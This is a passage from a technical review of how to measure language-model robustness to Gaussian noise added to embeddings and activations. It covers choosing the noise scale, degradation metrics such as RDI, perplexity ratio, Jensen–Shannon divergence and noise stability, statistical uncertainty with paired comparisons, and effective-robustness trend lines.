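These values are for activation noise, so they can't serve as settings for embedding noise, but they show that a fixed σ transfers poorly between models. The largest upper bound is 67 times the smallest. A σ of 0.05 is above the upper bound for four of the models, at or below the lower bound for three, and between the bounds only for Olmo3.1-32B. Each model's useful range is also narrow. Its upper bound is only about two to four times its lower bound, so a grid that rises tenfold at each step could miss the range.

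The upper bounds for σ do not show that Seed-OSS-36B is 67 times as robust as Mistral-Small-24B. Dropout provides a check because its effect is proportional to the vector. If it sets a share p of the coordinates to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, the relative noise is about √(p/(1 − p)), whatever the vector's length. At the upper bounds for dropout, the relative noise is between 0.9 and 2.5 in all eight models, so it varies less than threefold. Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3-32B tolerate almost the same dropout rate, 0.52 and 0.54, although their upper bounds for σ differ by a factor of 55. The simplest explanation is that the vectors receiving the noise are much larger in Qwen3-32B. This is only indirect evidence, because dropout and Gaussian noise disturb a model in different ways, and measuring the vectors would settle the question.

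The bounds also depend on how the researchers ask and score the questions. When the noise was weak, Olmo3.1-32B often answered that neither sentence had been disturbed, which counted as wrong and put its accuracy below 50%. The LawZero researchers therefore compared only its scores for the two allowed answers. If they had used its highest-scoring answer of any kind, its upper bound would have been 0.07 instead of 0.08, and it would have had no lower bound. The bounds also depend on sentence length, because models located the noise less accurately in shorter sentences. An earlier version of the study used the first σ beyond each threshold instead of the last one before it, which would have given slightly higher bounds from the same measurements.

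Noise below the lower bound may also still affect the model. With 1,000 trials, a model that can't detect the noise at all can easily score anywhere from 47% to 53%, which would hide a small effect. The noise may also change next-token probabilities at levels far too low to change the answer to a two-option question. Likewise, a model that can still tell a sentence about dogs from one about Rome may already have lost its ability to do arithmetic.

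The bounds for Olmo3.1-32B stayed fairly stable during training. The LawZero researchers repeated the calibration at four stages, from the base model to the finished version, and each time the lower bound was 0.01 or 0.02 and the upper bound was 0.07 or 0.08. A fixed grid would therefore have worked for comparing these stages.

Calibrating the noise separately for each model hides the differences in robustness that a test is meant to measure. If each model receives noise at its own upper bound, all of them get about 95% on the comprehension questions because the researcher chose σ to produce that score. The LawZero researchers could calibrate this way because they were studying a different question. A robustness test should report each model's bound as the result, preferably converted to relative noise so that models with larger activations don't gain an advantage.

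### Searching for a σ that works

A researcher can also choose σ less formally, by trying different values until one changes the scores but leaves the model's text readable. Searching helps to find a σ that distinguishes between models, since with too little noise every model keeps its clean score, and with too much they all score at chance. But a search also gives the researcher several chances to find a striking result, and a reader who sees only the chosen σ can't tell how many values were tried.

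When a researcher searches for the best noise level, part of the measured effect may be luck. An accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If a researcher tries ten noise levels that all have the same true effect, tests each on a separate set of 1,000 questions, and reports the best result, that result will overstate the effect by about 2.4 points on average.

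Jain and colleagues, for example, trained models at three noise levels and reported the one that scored best on AlpacaEval, the same instructions they used for their main results. They published some of the scores for all three levels. For a LLaMA-2 model trained on a dataset called Alpaca, the noisy versions scored 62.6%, 61.2% and 61.9%, against 48.3% without noise. Picking the best level added less than one point to a gain of about 14, so it can't explain that result. For a larger LLaMA-1 model trained by a method that needs fewer computing resources, the scores were 41.1%, 43.1% and 42.0%, against 41.1% without noise. The best level gained about two points, but the average gain was only about one.

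More data would reduce the role of luck, but testing at a single σ can mislead even when every score is exact. If one model holds up better under weak noise and another under strong noise, their ranking depends on σ. The choice can also favour a model unintentionally. Someone who tuned σ on Olmo3.1-32B might settle on 0.05, in the middle of its range. At that value, Llama3.1-8B would be well past its upper bound and Qwen3-32B would show no effect, so the ranking would depend mainly on which model was used to tune σ.

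The choice of test items can also introduce selection bias. Lu and colleagues kept a fact only if noise reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers by at least 0.5. This suited their purpose, since they could only repair predictions that noise had damaged. In a robustness test, the same filter would exaggerate the average damage by excluding the facts that noise affected least. They also drew noise only once per fact and used the same draw to select the fact and run the experiment. Some facts will have passed because of an unusually harmful draw, and their measured damage will be higher than a fresh draw would give.

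The remedy is to choose σ on one set of texts and report results on another, or to publish results for the whole range of values. Lu and colleagues did both for their main question, whether one component of the model helps it recall facts. They selected the component on half of their facts and tested it on the other half, then varied the noise from k = 1 to k = 4 without selecting again. Restoring the component helped at every level, but only a fifth as much at k = 1 as at k = 3, a difference that a single test at k = 3 would have missed.

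### What a report should state

The main result should be a sweep of σ that starts at zero. The run at zero gives the clean score under the same conditions as the noisy runs and reveals problems unrelated to noise, such as Olmo3.1-32B's tendency to answer "neither". Each step should increase σ by no more than about a factor of two, because an increase of that size can be enough to go from no visible effect to failure. The sweep should continue until performance collapses, although the highest values may break internal mechanisms in ways that unfamiliar text would not.

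Readers also need to know whether the stated number is a standard deviation, a variance or the limit of a uniform distribution. Since σ alone doesn't give the relative noise, they also need the typical length of the vectors that received the noise and how much those lengths vary. The lengths should be measured at the point where the noise was added. If a model rescales its embeddings after the table lookup, measuring before the rescaling and adding noise after it would give the wrong ratio.

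Researchers who add noise to activations should report which layers they perturbed and whether they added the noise to an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream. They should also report how many tokens they perturbed, how many noise draws they used and how they chose the range of σ.

A researcher can report all this in a few lines. They might write, for example, that they added independent Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all 512 tokens, straight after the lookup, in a model with d = 4,096 and a median embedding length of 1.0. The standard deviation was zero in the first run and then doubled at each step from 0.0005 to 0.064, with five draws at each value. A reader can multiply these standard deviations by √4,096 = 64 to find that the added noise ranged from about 3% of a typical embedding's length to about four times its length.

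## Measuring how much the output degrades

To plot degradation against σ, a researcher must reduce the model's outputs at each noise scale to one number. Accuracy and loss measure correctness, while other metrics measure stability. The choice of metric can change which of two models ranks as more robust.

### Lost accuracy

The accuracy drop is A₀ − A_σ, where A₀ is the share of questions the model answers correctly without noise and A_σ is the share at noise scale σ. Measuring it requires only questions with known answers, but the largest possible drop depends on A₀, so a weaker model can look more robust. On four-option questions, a model that starts at 86% loses 61 points when noise reduces it to guessing, while a model that starts at 30% loses only 5.

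Dividing by the clean score partly corrects for this. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, call the result the Robustness Degradation Index:

RDI(ε) = (A₀ − A_ε) / A₀

Yadav and colleagues defined the RDI for text noise, so ε here is a corruption rate, the share of characters or words corrupted, rather than a noise vector. The same formula works with σ in place of ε. They compared LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens over many steps, with LLaMA-3-8B, which writes from left to right. On trivia questions, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 18.5% to an average of 12.8% over 32 noise conditions, and LLaMA-3's fell from 54.5% to 32.3%. The RDI was 0.32 for LLaDA and 0.41 for LLaMA-3, so LLaDA was more robust by this measure, yet LLaMA-3 answered two and a half times as many noisy questions correctly. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise reading the index together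 with the accuracy under noise.

An RDI of 1 means that every noisy answer is wrong. On multiple-choice questions, a model that guesses still gets some answers right, which keeps its expected RDI below 1. If noise reduces the model that starts at 86% accuracy to guessing among four options, its expected RDI is 0.71. A chance-corrected score removes this limit.

The RDI falls below zero whenever noise happens to raise accuracy, although Yadav and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. Replacing negative values with zero would bias the average upwards, because chance gains in accuracy could no longer offset chance losses. LLaDA's average accuracies on the trivia questions imply a mean RDI of 0.308. The published value is 0.319, which differs in the direction that such a replacement would produce.

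To summarize a whole curve, they add up the area under it:

AURDI ≈ Σ RDI(ε) · Δε

The corruption rates stop at 0.30 and RDI can't exceed 1, so the area under the RDI curve is at most 0.30. The published values go up to 0.77, so they must use a different scaling, perhaps an average over the rates. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives the average relative drop, which avoids this confusion.

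When σ is on the horizontal axis, the area under the curve also depends on the axis scale. If σ doubles at each step, the last step covers half the range of a linear axis, so the area mostly reflects the strongest noise. A logarithmic axis gives each doubling equal weight but cannot include σ = 0. On either scale, a model whose output degrades early and then levels off can have the same area as one whose output degrades later but more sharply.

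Accuracy is a coarse measure in small tests. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* reports a gain of 0.67 percentage points for GPT-2 on science questions under weak embedding noise. The test used 100 questions with three noise draws each, so the gain is two extra correct answers out of 300.

### Added loss and the degradation ratio

The added loss is ΔL = L_σ − L₀, the average prediction loss per token with noise minus the average without it. Because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, the degradation ratio follows directly:

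D(σ) = perplexity under noise / clean perplexity = exp(L_σ − L₀)

Adding 0.1 to the loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.11, and adding 1 multiplies it by about 2.72. The 51-fold and 776-fold increases in perplexity that Agarwal and colleagues measured correspond to added losses of 3.9 and 6.7.

Both measures use the probability that the model gives to each actual next token in a text. The researcher normally supplies the true preceding tokens at every position, so that one bad prediction doesn't change the context for later predictions.

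A ratio of 1 between noisy and clean perplexity means the noise did no damage on average. The ratio can also fall below 1, as in *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, where the weakest noise lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 44.80 to 44.79. It has no upper limit, because the loss grows indefinitely as the probability of the right token approaches zero. The model does no better than an even guess over its vocabulary when the ratio reaches the vocabulary size divided by the clean perplexity. For Agarwal and colleagues' model this is about 520, so the model still did much better than an even guess when its perplexity had risen 51-fold.

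Average loss doesn't show how the damage is spread across tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the average rises by 0.1 whether the loss rises by 10 on ten tokens or by 0.1 on every token. Perplexity rises by 11% in both cases, but the first model makes a few very bad predictions, while the second has become slightly less certain everywhere. Plotting the added loss of each token distinguishes the two cases.

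Researchers also need to say how they average over noise draws. If two draws give ratios of 2 and 8, the mean ratio is 5, but averaging the added losses and then exponentiating gives 4. Agarwal and colleagues reported medians, with intervals containing the middle 95% of their results, which stops a few extreme subsamples from dominating.

Loss per token is not directly comparable between models that use different tokenizers. Suppose noise adds 100 to each of two models' total loss on the same passage. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,250, the added loss per token is 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 for the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives the same value for both.

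### Unchanged top answers

A researcher can also ignore the right answers and check whether the model's own most probable token stays the same:

top-1 match = (number of positions where the clean and noisy top tokens agree) / (number of positions)

This is the simplest measure of stability. It needs no labels, and it needs no probabilities if the researcher checks only the next token after a fixed text. Scores run from 0 to 1, but a badly broken model that always chooses a common token such as "the" can still score above 0, because the model sometimes chooses that token without noise too.

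Top-1 match doesn't detect changes that leave the same token on top. If the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the result still counts as a perfect match. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift in their probabilities, from 0.41 and 0.40 to 0.40 and 0.41, counts as a complete change. Tao and colleagues used top-1 match only where a coarser measure was enough.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence and retained agreement

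Tao and colleagues' main measure compares all the next-token probabilities. Let p be the clean distribution, q the noisy one, and m = (p + q)/2 their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

where the sums run over the whole vocabulary. If "Seattle" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the other tokens divide the rest in the same proportions as before, JS is about 0.063. Two identical distributions give 0. If no token has any probability in both distributions, m is half of p wherever p is positive and half of q wherever q is positive, so every logarithm is ln 2 and JS reaches its ceiling of about 0.693.

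Computing JS requires the model's full next-token distribution, which commercial services usually don't return. JS also doesn't distinguish improvement from degradation, and it gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If noise cuts the right token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the other tokens keep their proportions, the loss on that token rises by 4.6 but JS is only about 0.003. Added loss is better for detecting such drops, and JS is better when a few extreme losses would outweigh all the others.

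Tao and colleagues report 1 − JS, which they call retained agreement. It is 1 when there is no noise. Because they use natural logarithms, its minimum is 1 − 0.693, or about 0.31, which it reaches when the two distributions have nothing in common. With base-2 logarithms, the minimum would be 0, so scores from two studies can be compared directly only if both use the same base.

They fitted each model's retained agreement with the curve

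1 − JS(ε) = A·exp(−kε) + (1 − A)

over corruption rates from 0 to 0.5. The curve starts at 1 and levels off at 1 − A. The amplitude A is therefore the amount of agreement that noise can eventually remove, and k is the rate at which it does so. Half of A has gone when ε reaches 0.69/k. At the very start, the agreement falls with a slope of Ak.

The fit determines the initial slope more precisely than A or k alone. Curves with A = 0.53, k = 1.89 and A = 0.75, k = 1.33 start with the same slope and stay within 0.01 of each other up to ε = 0.2, even though the first k is about 40% larger. Tao and colleagues therefore rescaled their curves to remove differences in A before comparing decay rates.

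The fitted values of A for language models ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. An A of 0.75 implies that agreement would level off at 0.25, which is below the lowest value 1 − JS can take. That curve can fit the data up to the tested rate of 0.5, but it can't be right for much heavier noise.

The formula needs several checks before anyone uses it with σ. A corruption rate can't exceed 1, but σ has no upper limit, and its effect depends on the size of the embeddings. Researchers who compare k across models should therefore fit the curve to relative noise instead of σ.

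The exponential curve may also have the wrong shape for Gaussian noise. When the corruption rate ε is very small, doubling it roughly doubles the number of damaged words without damaging each one more, so JS at first grows in proportion to ε. Gaussian noise changes every chosen token at any nonzero σ, and a larger σ changes each one more. When the noise is weak, the output probabilities change roughly in proportion to σ, and JS grows with the square of those changes. Retained agreement should therefore start out flat, like 1 − cσ² for some constant c, while the exponential curve slopes downwards from the start.

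One remedy is to replace kε with (kσ)^β and fit β as well. Tao and colleagues fitted this form to their text-noise results for models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They found a β of 0.96 for character noise and 1.18 for word noise, close to the plain exponential's value of 1. Under weak Gaussian noise, β should be closer to 2. The researcher should plot the fitted curve over the measurements and check that the sweep reaches the plateau, since otherwise the data don't determine A well.

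The clean run also has to match the noisy runs in everything except the noise. When Tao and colleagues removed words, their code also tidied the spaces between the remaining ones, so they computed the clean distribution on text with tidied spaces too. Otherwise, they would have counted the effect of the spacing change as damage from the noise.

### Noise stability

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, use a measure from the mathematical study of functions with many inputs. They draw a random input X whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussian numbers, draw a second such vector Z, and mix them:

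Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between X and Y. The noise stability of a function f is the average product of its two outputs:

Stab_ρ(f) = E[f(X)·f(Y)]

For example, f could be a model's score for one token. Because ρ² and 1 − ρ² add up to 1, Y has the same distribution as X, so vectors keep their typical length, whereas ordinary Gaussian noise makes them longer. Y is ρ times a noisy copy of X, with relative noise of √(1 − ρ²)/ρ, which is about 0.48 for ρ = 0.9 and 1.7 for ρ = 0.5.

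The average product is not yet a correlation, because it also depends on the size of the outputs. Doubling every output quadruples it. Haris and colleagues derive its exact value for the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0:

E[ReLU(X)·ReLU(Y)] = (1/2π)·(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))

At ρ = 0 the two inputs are unrelated, but the formula gives 0.16 because ReLU never returns a negative number. Subtracting the squared mean of f and dividing by the variance of f gives a true correlation. For ReLU, this correlation is 0 at ρ = 0, about 0.87 at ρ = 0.9 and 1 at ρ = 1. A robustness test should use this normalized version because its maximum is always 1.

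High stability also limits how complicated f can be. Any such function splits into polynomial parts of increasing degree, and noise multiplies the contribution of the degree-j part by ρ^j. At ρ = 0.9, the linear part keeps 90% of its contribution, while the degree-20 part keeps only 12%. A function whose stability is close to its maximum must therefore consist mostly of low-degree parts. For example, if stability at ρ = 0.9 is within 1% of its maximum, the parts of degree 15 and above make up at most 1.3% of the function's total weight.

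Earlier work on transformers measured average sensitivity instead. For inputs of +1 and −1, the influence of position i is

Infᵢ = E[((f(x) − f(x with position i flipped))/2)²]

and average sensitivity is the sum over all positions. In a language model, this corresponds to changing one token at a time while leaving the rest alone. Noise stability perturbs every input at once, as a Gaussian noise test on running text does, and it extends more naturally to continuous inputs.

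Haris and colleagues studied the influence of single tokens by giving GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma inputs of 256 tokens and measuring how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each token's embedding. Every token had some influence, and the first and last had the most. Only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, far fewer than the 1,024 that a theorem about average sensitivity allows. Part of this gap arises because at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total. But even five such tokens account for at least half of the influence, so it is concentrated in a few tokens.

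They also used both measures to put upper bounds on the weight of the high-degree parts, from about degree 15 upwards. Noise stability gave the smaller bound each time: 0.0005 versus 0.003 for GPT-2, 0.02 versus 0.19 for RoBERTa, and 0.016 versus 0.043 for Gemma. These bounds limit the models' complexity but don't measure how much any of the three degrades at a given σ.

For a single attention layer with very wide vectors and a particularly simple weight matrix, stability provably grows in proportion to ρ. With random weights, stability also depends on the probability that a token attends to the same place before and after noise is added. Both proofs leave out residual connections and normalization.

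Their extension to many layers is less reliable. They estimate stability after several ReLU layers by feeding each layer's average product into the next as if it were a correlation. But the ReLU formula returns 0.5 at ρ = 1, so two identical inputs would appear to lose half their agreement in one layer, even though their outputs are still identical. A similar calculation for a stack of transformer layers predicted that stability would level off above zero, but in some of their experiments it fell to zero because the outputs were shrinking.

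Haris and colleagues also tested noise stability as a training aid. They replaced some input tokens at random, instead of adding Gaussian noise, and rewarded the model for giving similar output probabilities for the original and altered inputs. On an addition task, training took about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500. On a small sample of Wikipedia text, the model reached 70% accuracy in 1,000 steps instead of 4,000. The Wikipedia model had four layers and a vocabulary of 500 tokens. The experiments do not show whether this training lowers perplexity under embedding noise.

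Another experiment shows why stability isn't always good. It trained a transformer to report whether the number of ones in a few hidden positions is odd, so changing the bit in any one of them reverses the correct answer. The untrained model was very stable because it had not yet learned to use those positions, and its stability fell as it learned the task. A stability score should therefore be reported with a measure of correctness.

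### Repeated draws and uncertainty

Whatever the measure, its value would change with another set of noise draws or test texts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two similar sources of variation in ordinary evaluations, where a model can give different answers to the same question:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

In a Gaussian noise test, the variation within a question or text comes from the noise draws. If the researcher uses N texts and K independent draws for each, the standard error of the average score is

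SE = √( (V_texts + V_draws / K) / N )

Suppose V_texts is 0.04, V_draws is 0.12 and N is 400. The standard error is 0.020 with one draw per text and 0.013 with four, but getting it below 0.010 requires more texts, however many draws are used. If the test is rerun on the same texts, the spread of the averages includes the variation between draws but not the variation between texts.

If there are many texts, one random draw for each may be enough. Tao and colleagues averaged over at least 1,000 inputs and found that a new set of random text corruptions changed the average by less than 0.3%. They still used ten sets to compare models before and after training, where small differences mattered more.

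Comparing two models on the same texts removes much of the remaining variation, because a text that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

so the more closely the two scores rise and fall together, the smaller it gets. Wang gives an example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half of them, a difference has to reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the researcher treats the scores as unrelated. Pairing the problems and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

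Researchers can also pair the noise draws. Li and colleagues used the same three sets of random numbers for their standard and modified looped transformers. Pairing the draws requires vectors of the same width, and it helps most when the models share an embedding table. If the models were trained separately, coordinate 17 in one may be unrelated to coordinate 17 in the other, so the same random numbers may not cause similar damage, though the researcher can still test both models on the same texts.

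Suppose that two models receive noise on the same six texts, and that averaging over five shared draws gives these added losses (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

The mean difference is 0.10. The standard deviation of the six differences is 0.069, so the standard error is 0.069/√6 = 0.028. For six values, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the mean, which gives 0.10 ± 0.07, or roughly 0.03 to 0.17. Taking exponentials, model A's degradation ratio is between 3% and 19% higher than model B's. (With hundreds of texts the multiplier would be 1.96.)

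If the researcher ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 0.20, seven times as large, and the interval would run from about −0.34 to 0.54. The unpaired interval is wider only because it includes the large differences between texts, which affect both models alike.

The calculation treats each text as one observation. Counting every token separately would make the interval far too narrow, because one noise draw affects many tokens in the same text. The five draws for each text also have to be averaged before the calculation, because they all use the same text.

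A confidence interval reflects only the variation sampled to compute it. Yadav and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling their 32 noise conditions, all applied to the same sets of 200 questions. Such an interval indicates how much the result might change with other similar noise conditions, but not with new questions. Resampling the σ values in a sweep would have the same weakness, and neighbouring σ values also give very similar results.

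Comparing two training methods requires training several models with each, using different random seeds, and treating each trained model as one observation. A different seed gives different weights, which may respond differently to noise. Adding texts or noise draws only measures the existing weights more precisely. With only three pairs of models, the multiplier on the standard error for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, so a difference has to be large and consistent across pairs to be distinguished from chance.

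## Separating robustness from task accuracy

Ranking models by their scores on noisy inputs can just repeat their ranking on clean inputs, so even a precisely measured difference between two models under noise may have little to do with robustness.

Ranking models by how little they change under noise is no better. A model that answers "A" to every question is perfectly stable because its answer doesn't depend on the input, but it scores only about 25% on four-option questions. Likewise, a language model that always assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary has a degradation ratio of exactly 1 at every σ.

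A model can be stable without being able to do its task, as the untrained transformer in Haris and colleagues' experiment was. Researchers therefore need to check that the model works. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* used easy comprehension questions for this check. In a robustness test, the score on clean inputs provides it, so researchers have to report both that score and how far it falls under noise.

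Accuracy and robustness to noise can also vary independently. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) studies models like CLIP, which turn images and texts into vectors in a shared space so that the model can match an image with the closest text. The text vectors lie some distance away from the image vectors. The researchers moved all the text vectors by the same amount to close or widen this gap, and added Gaussian noise to them. Closing the gap left accuracy unchanged but made every model they tried much more robust to the noise, and widening it made them much less robust. A comparison of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. (Since these vectors summarize whole texts, this is activation noise.)

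### Four comparisons of the same two models

Suppose two models answer four-option questions with and without noise. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% | |
| Accuracy under noise | 72% | 49% | |
| Points lost | 18 | 11 | B |
| Share of accuracy lost | 20.0% | 18.3% | B |
| Share of score above chance lost | 27.7% | 31.4% | A |
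| Distance from an illustrative trend | +1.5 points | −0.5 points | A |

The last two rows need some explanation. A model that guesses gets 25% of the questions right, so only the part of the score above 25% reflects any ability. The chance-corrected score is

(accuracy − 25) / (100 − 25)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Model A falls from 0.867 to 0.627 and model B from 0.467 to 0.320. As a share of the clean value, A loses 18/65, or 27.7%, and B loses 11/35, or 31.4%.

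For the last row, suppose that many other models have taken the same test and that their scores follow the line

noisy = 25 + 0.7 × (clean − 25)

The line predicts 70.5% for model A and 49.5% for model B. Model A does 1.5 points better than predicted and model B does 0.5 points worse.

Each of the four comparisons assumes something about how equally robust models of different accuracy would behave. Counting points lost assumes that they all lose the same number of points, so noisy = clean − c for some constant c. Dividing by the clean score assumes that they all keep the same fraction of it, so noisy = k × clean for some constant k. Chance correction assumes that their scores lie on a line through the point where both scores are 25%. The illustrative trend also passes through that point, which is why the last two rows agree.

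The constant-answer model shows why the line should pass through chance. It scores 25% with and without noise, which is exactly what a line through chance predicts. The line noisy = 0.8 × clean would predict a score of 20% with noise, so a useless model would look 5 points more robust than expected. That line would also reverse the order of the two working models, with model A exactly on the line and model B one point above it.

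Chance correction is unreliable when a model's clean accuracy is close to chance. A model with a clean accuracy of 27% is only 2 points above chance, and on 1,000 questions the standard error of its score is 1.4 points, so the share of those 2 points that it loses under noise is almost meaningless. A model can also score below 25% if noise stops it from giving a valid option, and it then loses more than 100% of its score above chance.

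The differences in the last row are small as well. On 1,000 questions, model A's noisy accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points, about the same as its distance from the trend line. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take about 8,000 questions, even if the researcher knew the clean scores and the trend line exactly.

### Effective robustness

Instead of assuming a line, a researcher can fit one to the scores of many models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced this method with 204 image classifiers in 213 test settings. They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on shifted data and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The model that ends at 76% is more accurate on the shifted data, but part of that is just its higher starting accuracy. They define effective robustness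 as

ρ(f) = accuracy of f under shift − β(standard accuracy of f)

where β(x) is the accuracy under shift that the trend predicts for a model with standard accuracy x. In the example above, ρ is +1.5 points for model A and −0.5 points for model B.

To fit the trend, the researcher

1. measures the standard and shifted accuracy of many baseline models;
2. converts each accuracy p to log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p));
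3. fits a straight line to the converted values by least squares, logit(shifted) = w × logit(standard) + b;
4. uses the line to predict the candidate model's shifted accuracy, converts the prediction back to a percentage, and subtracts it from the accuracy the model really had.

The conversion to log-odds matters because equally robust models can lose different numbers of percentage points if they start at different accuracies. Suppose w = 1 and b = −0.5. The shift then divides every model's odds of being right by e^0.5, or about 1.65. A model at 60% falls to 47.6%, and one at 90% falls to 84.5%. They lose 12.4 and 5.5 points, but both have an effective robustness of zero.

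Taori and colleagues fitted the line only to 78 standard models, which had no special training for robustness. If such training worked, including the models that had it would have raised the line and hidden part of the benefit. For ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard test set, the line explained nearly all the variation between standard models (r² = 1.00). For one set of video frames, r² was 0.83, so a small distance from that line is weaker evidence of a difference in robustness. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) later tested the pattern on about 3,000 trained models and, for some of them, on checkpoints saved during training.

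A model with a high ρ isn't necessarily useful, because training can lower both scores and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of the specially trained model minus that of the same model without the special training. On one set of video frames, classifiers trained against adversarial attacks were on average 6.7 points above the line, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points, so the ordinary models were more accurate on those frames.

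The trend isn't always a straight line, even in log-odds. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one classifier, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among more accurate models each extra point of standard accuracy came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. A noise test could show a similar bend if the researcher kept only the questions on which noise had changed one model's answers.

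Multiple-choice questions need a further adjustment, because a straight line in log-odds doesn't pass through the point where both scores are at chance. With w = 1 and b = −0.5, the predicted score for a model at 25% is 16.8%, so the constant-answer model would have an effective robustness of 8 points. Converting the chance-corrected score to log-odds, and fixing b at a value that fits models that score well above chance, corrects this. Models at or below chance then have no log-odds and drop out of the fit. The issue hardly arises on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and a chance level of 0.1%.

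### Which models and which reference data

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to language models. They tested over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the reference dataset. For the shifted data, they used 15 other question-answering datasets, which drew on sources such as Amazon reviews, medical articles and school exams. They fitted the trend to models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD.

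Among the fine-tuned models, architecture had no effect on effective robustness, and size had little. Two training methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, gave no noticeable gain. Models that had seen no SQuAD examples, or only a few in the prompt, were well above the trend. Effective robustness fell as Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024.

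Those models were above the trend, but they weren't better at answering unfamiliar questions. The model with the highest SQuAD score scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model that learned from examples in its prompt, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. The prompted model was "more robust" only because its SQuAD score was lower. Most of the prompted models also lost their robustness advantage on SearchQA, which uses quiz-show questions.

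Awadalla and colleagues list the use of a single reference dataset as a limitation, and later work showed that the choice of reference can change which models look more robust. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set throughout. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when the reference was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

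The reversal occurs because a model does worse on a reference set that doesn't match its training data, so the trend predicts a lower score for it on the shifted data, and the model then exceeds that prediction. The prompted models in the question-answering study hadn't trained on SQuAD, while the models that defined the trend had. Some of the prompted models' apparent robustness may therefore come from the choice of SQuAD as the reference.

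Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict the shifted score from two reference scores, x and y, one for each training distribution:

logit(shifted) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

They tried this on 148 models trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), or on both. With CIFAR-10 as the only reference, the ImageNet models were on average 3.9 points above the trend on the shifted test set CIFAR-10.2. Adding ImageNet as a second reference reduced this gap to 0.6 points, and the average prediction error across all the models fell from 2.2 points to just under one. But the method needs more models, because fitting a plane takes more data than fitting a line, and each further training distribution adds another dimension.

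Training data also turn out to matter most for modern language models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used over 6,000 checkpoints to relate a model's loss on one collection of text to its loss on another, or on the correct answers to test questions. The relation follows a curve of the form

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model with those training data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved it only slightly, even when they replaced a Llama transformer with Mamba, which works on a different principle. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect.

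A language model can deviate from the trend between task accuracy and robustness because it was pretrained on different data from the other models, and in that case it would be wrong to credit its architecture. A fair baseline would consist of models with the same pretraining data as the model being tested. This is difficult to arrange for commercial models because their developers rarely publish the data.

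### A trend for Gaussian noise

Nobody appears to have fitted such a trend to language models under Gaussian noise. Taori and colleagues included Gaussian noise among 38 kinds of image corruption and fitted a trend to the average accuracy under corruption, so the method extends to artificial noise. The curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues relate losses on different texts without added noise.

This study would need a separate trend for each noise level, because the trend line goes from noisy accuracy equal to clean accuracy when there is no noise to flat at chance when the noise is very strong. The slope of 0.7 in the earlier example would therefore apply to only one noise level. The relative noise would also have to be the same in every model.

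Checkpoints would provide enough data points with little extra compute. Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected between 200 and 800 for each model configuration, across different sizes and random seeds. But neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are nearly the same model, so a few hundred of them provide much less information than a few hundred separately trained models. They could show the shape of the trend, but estimating its uncertainty would require separate training runs.

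### Matching models on clean performance

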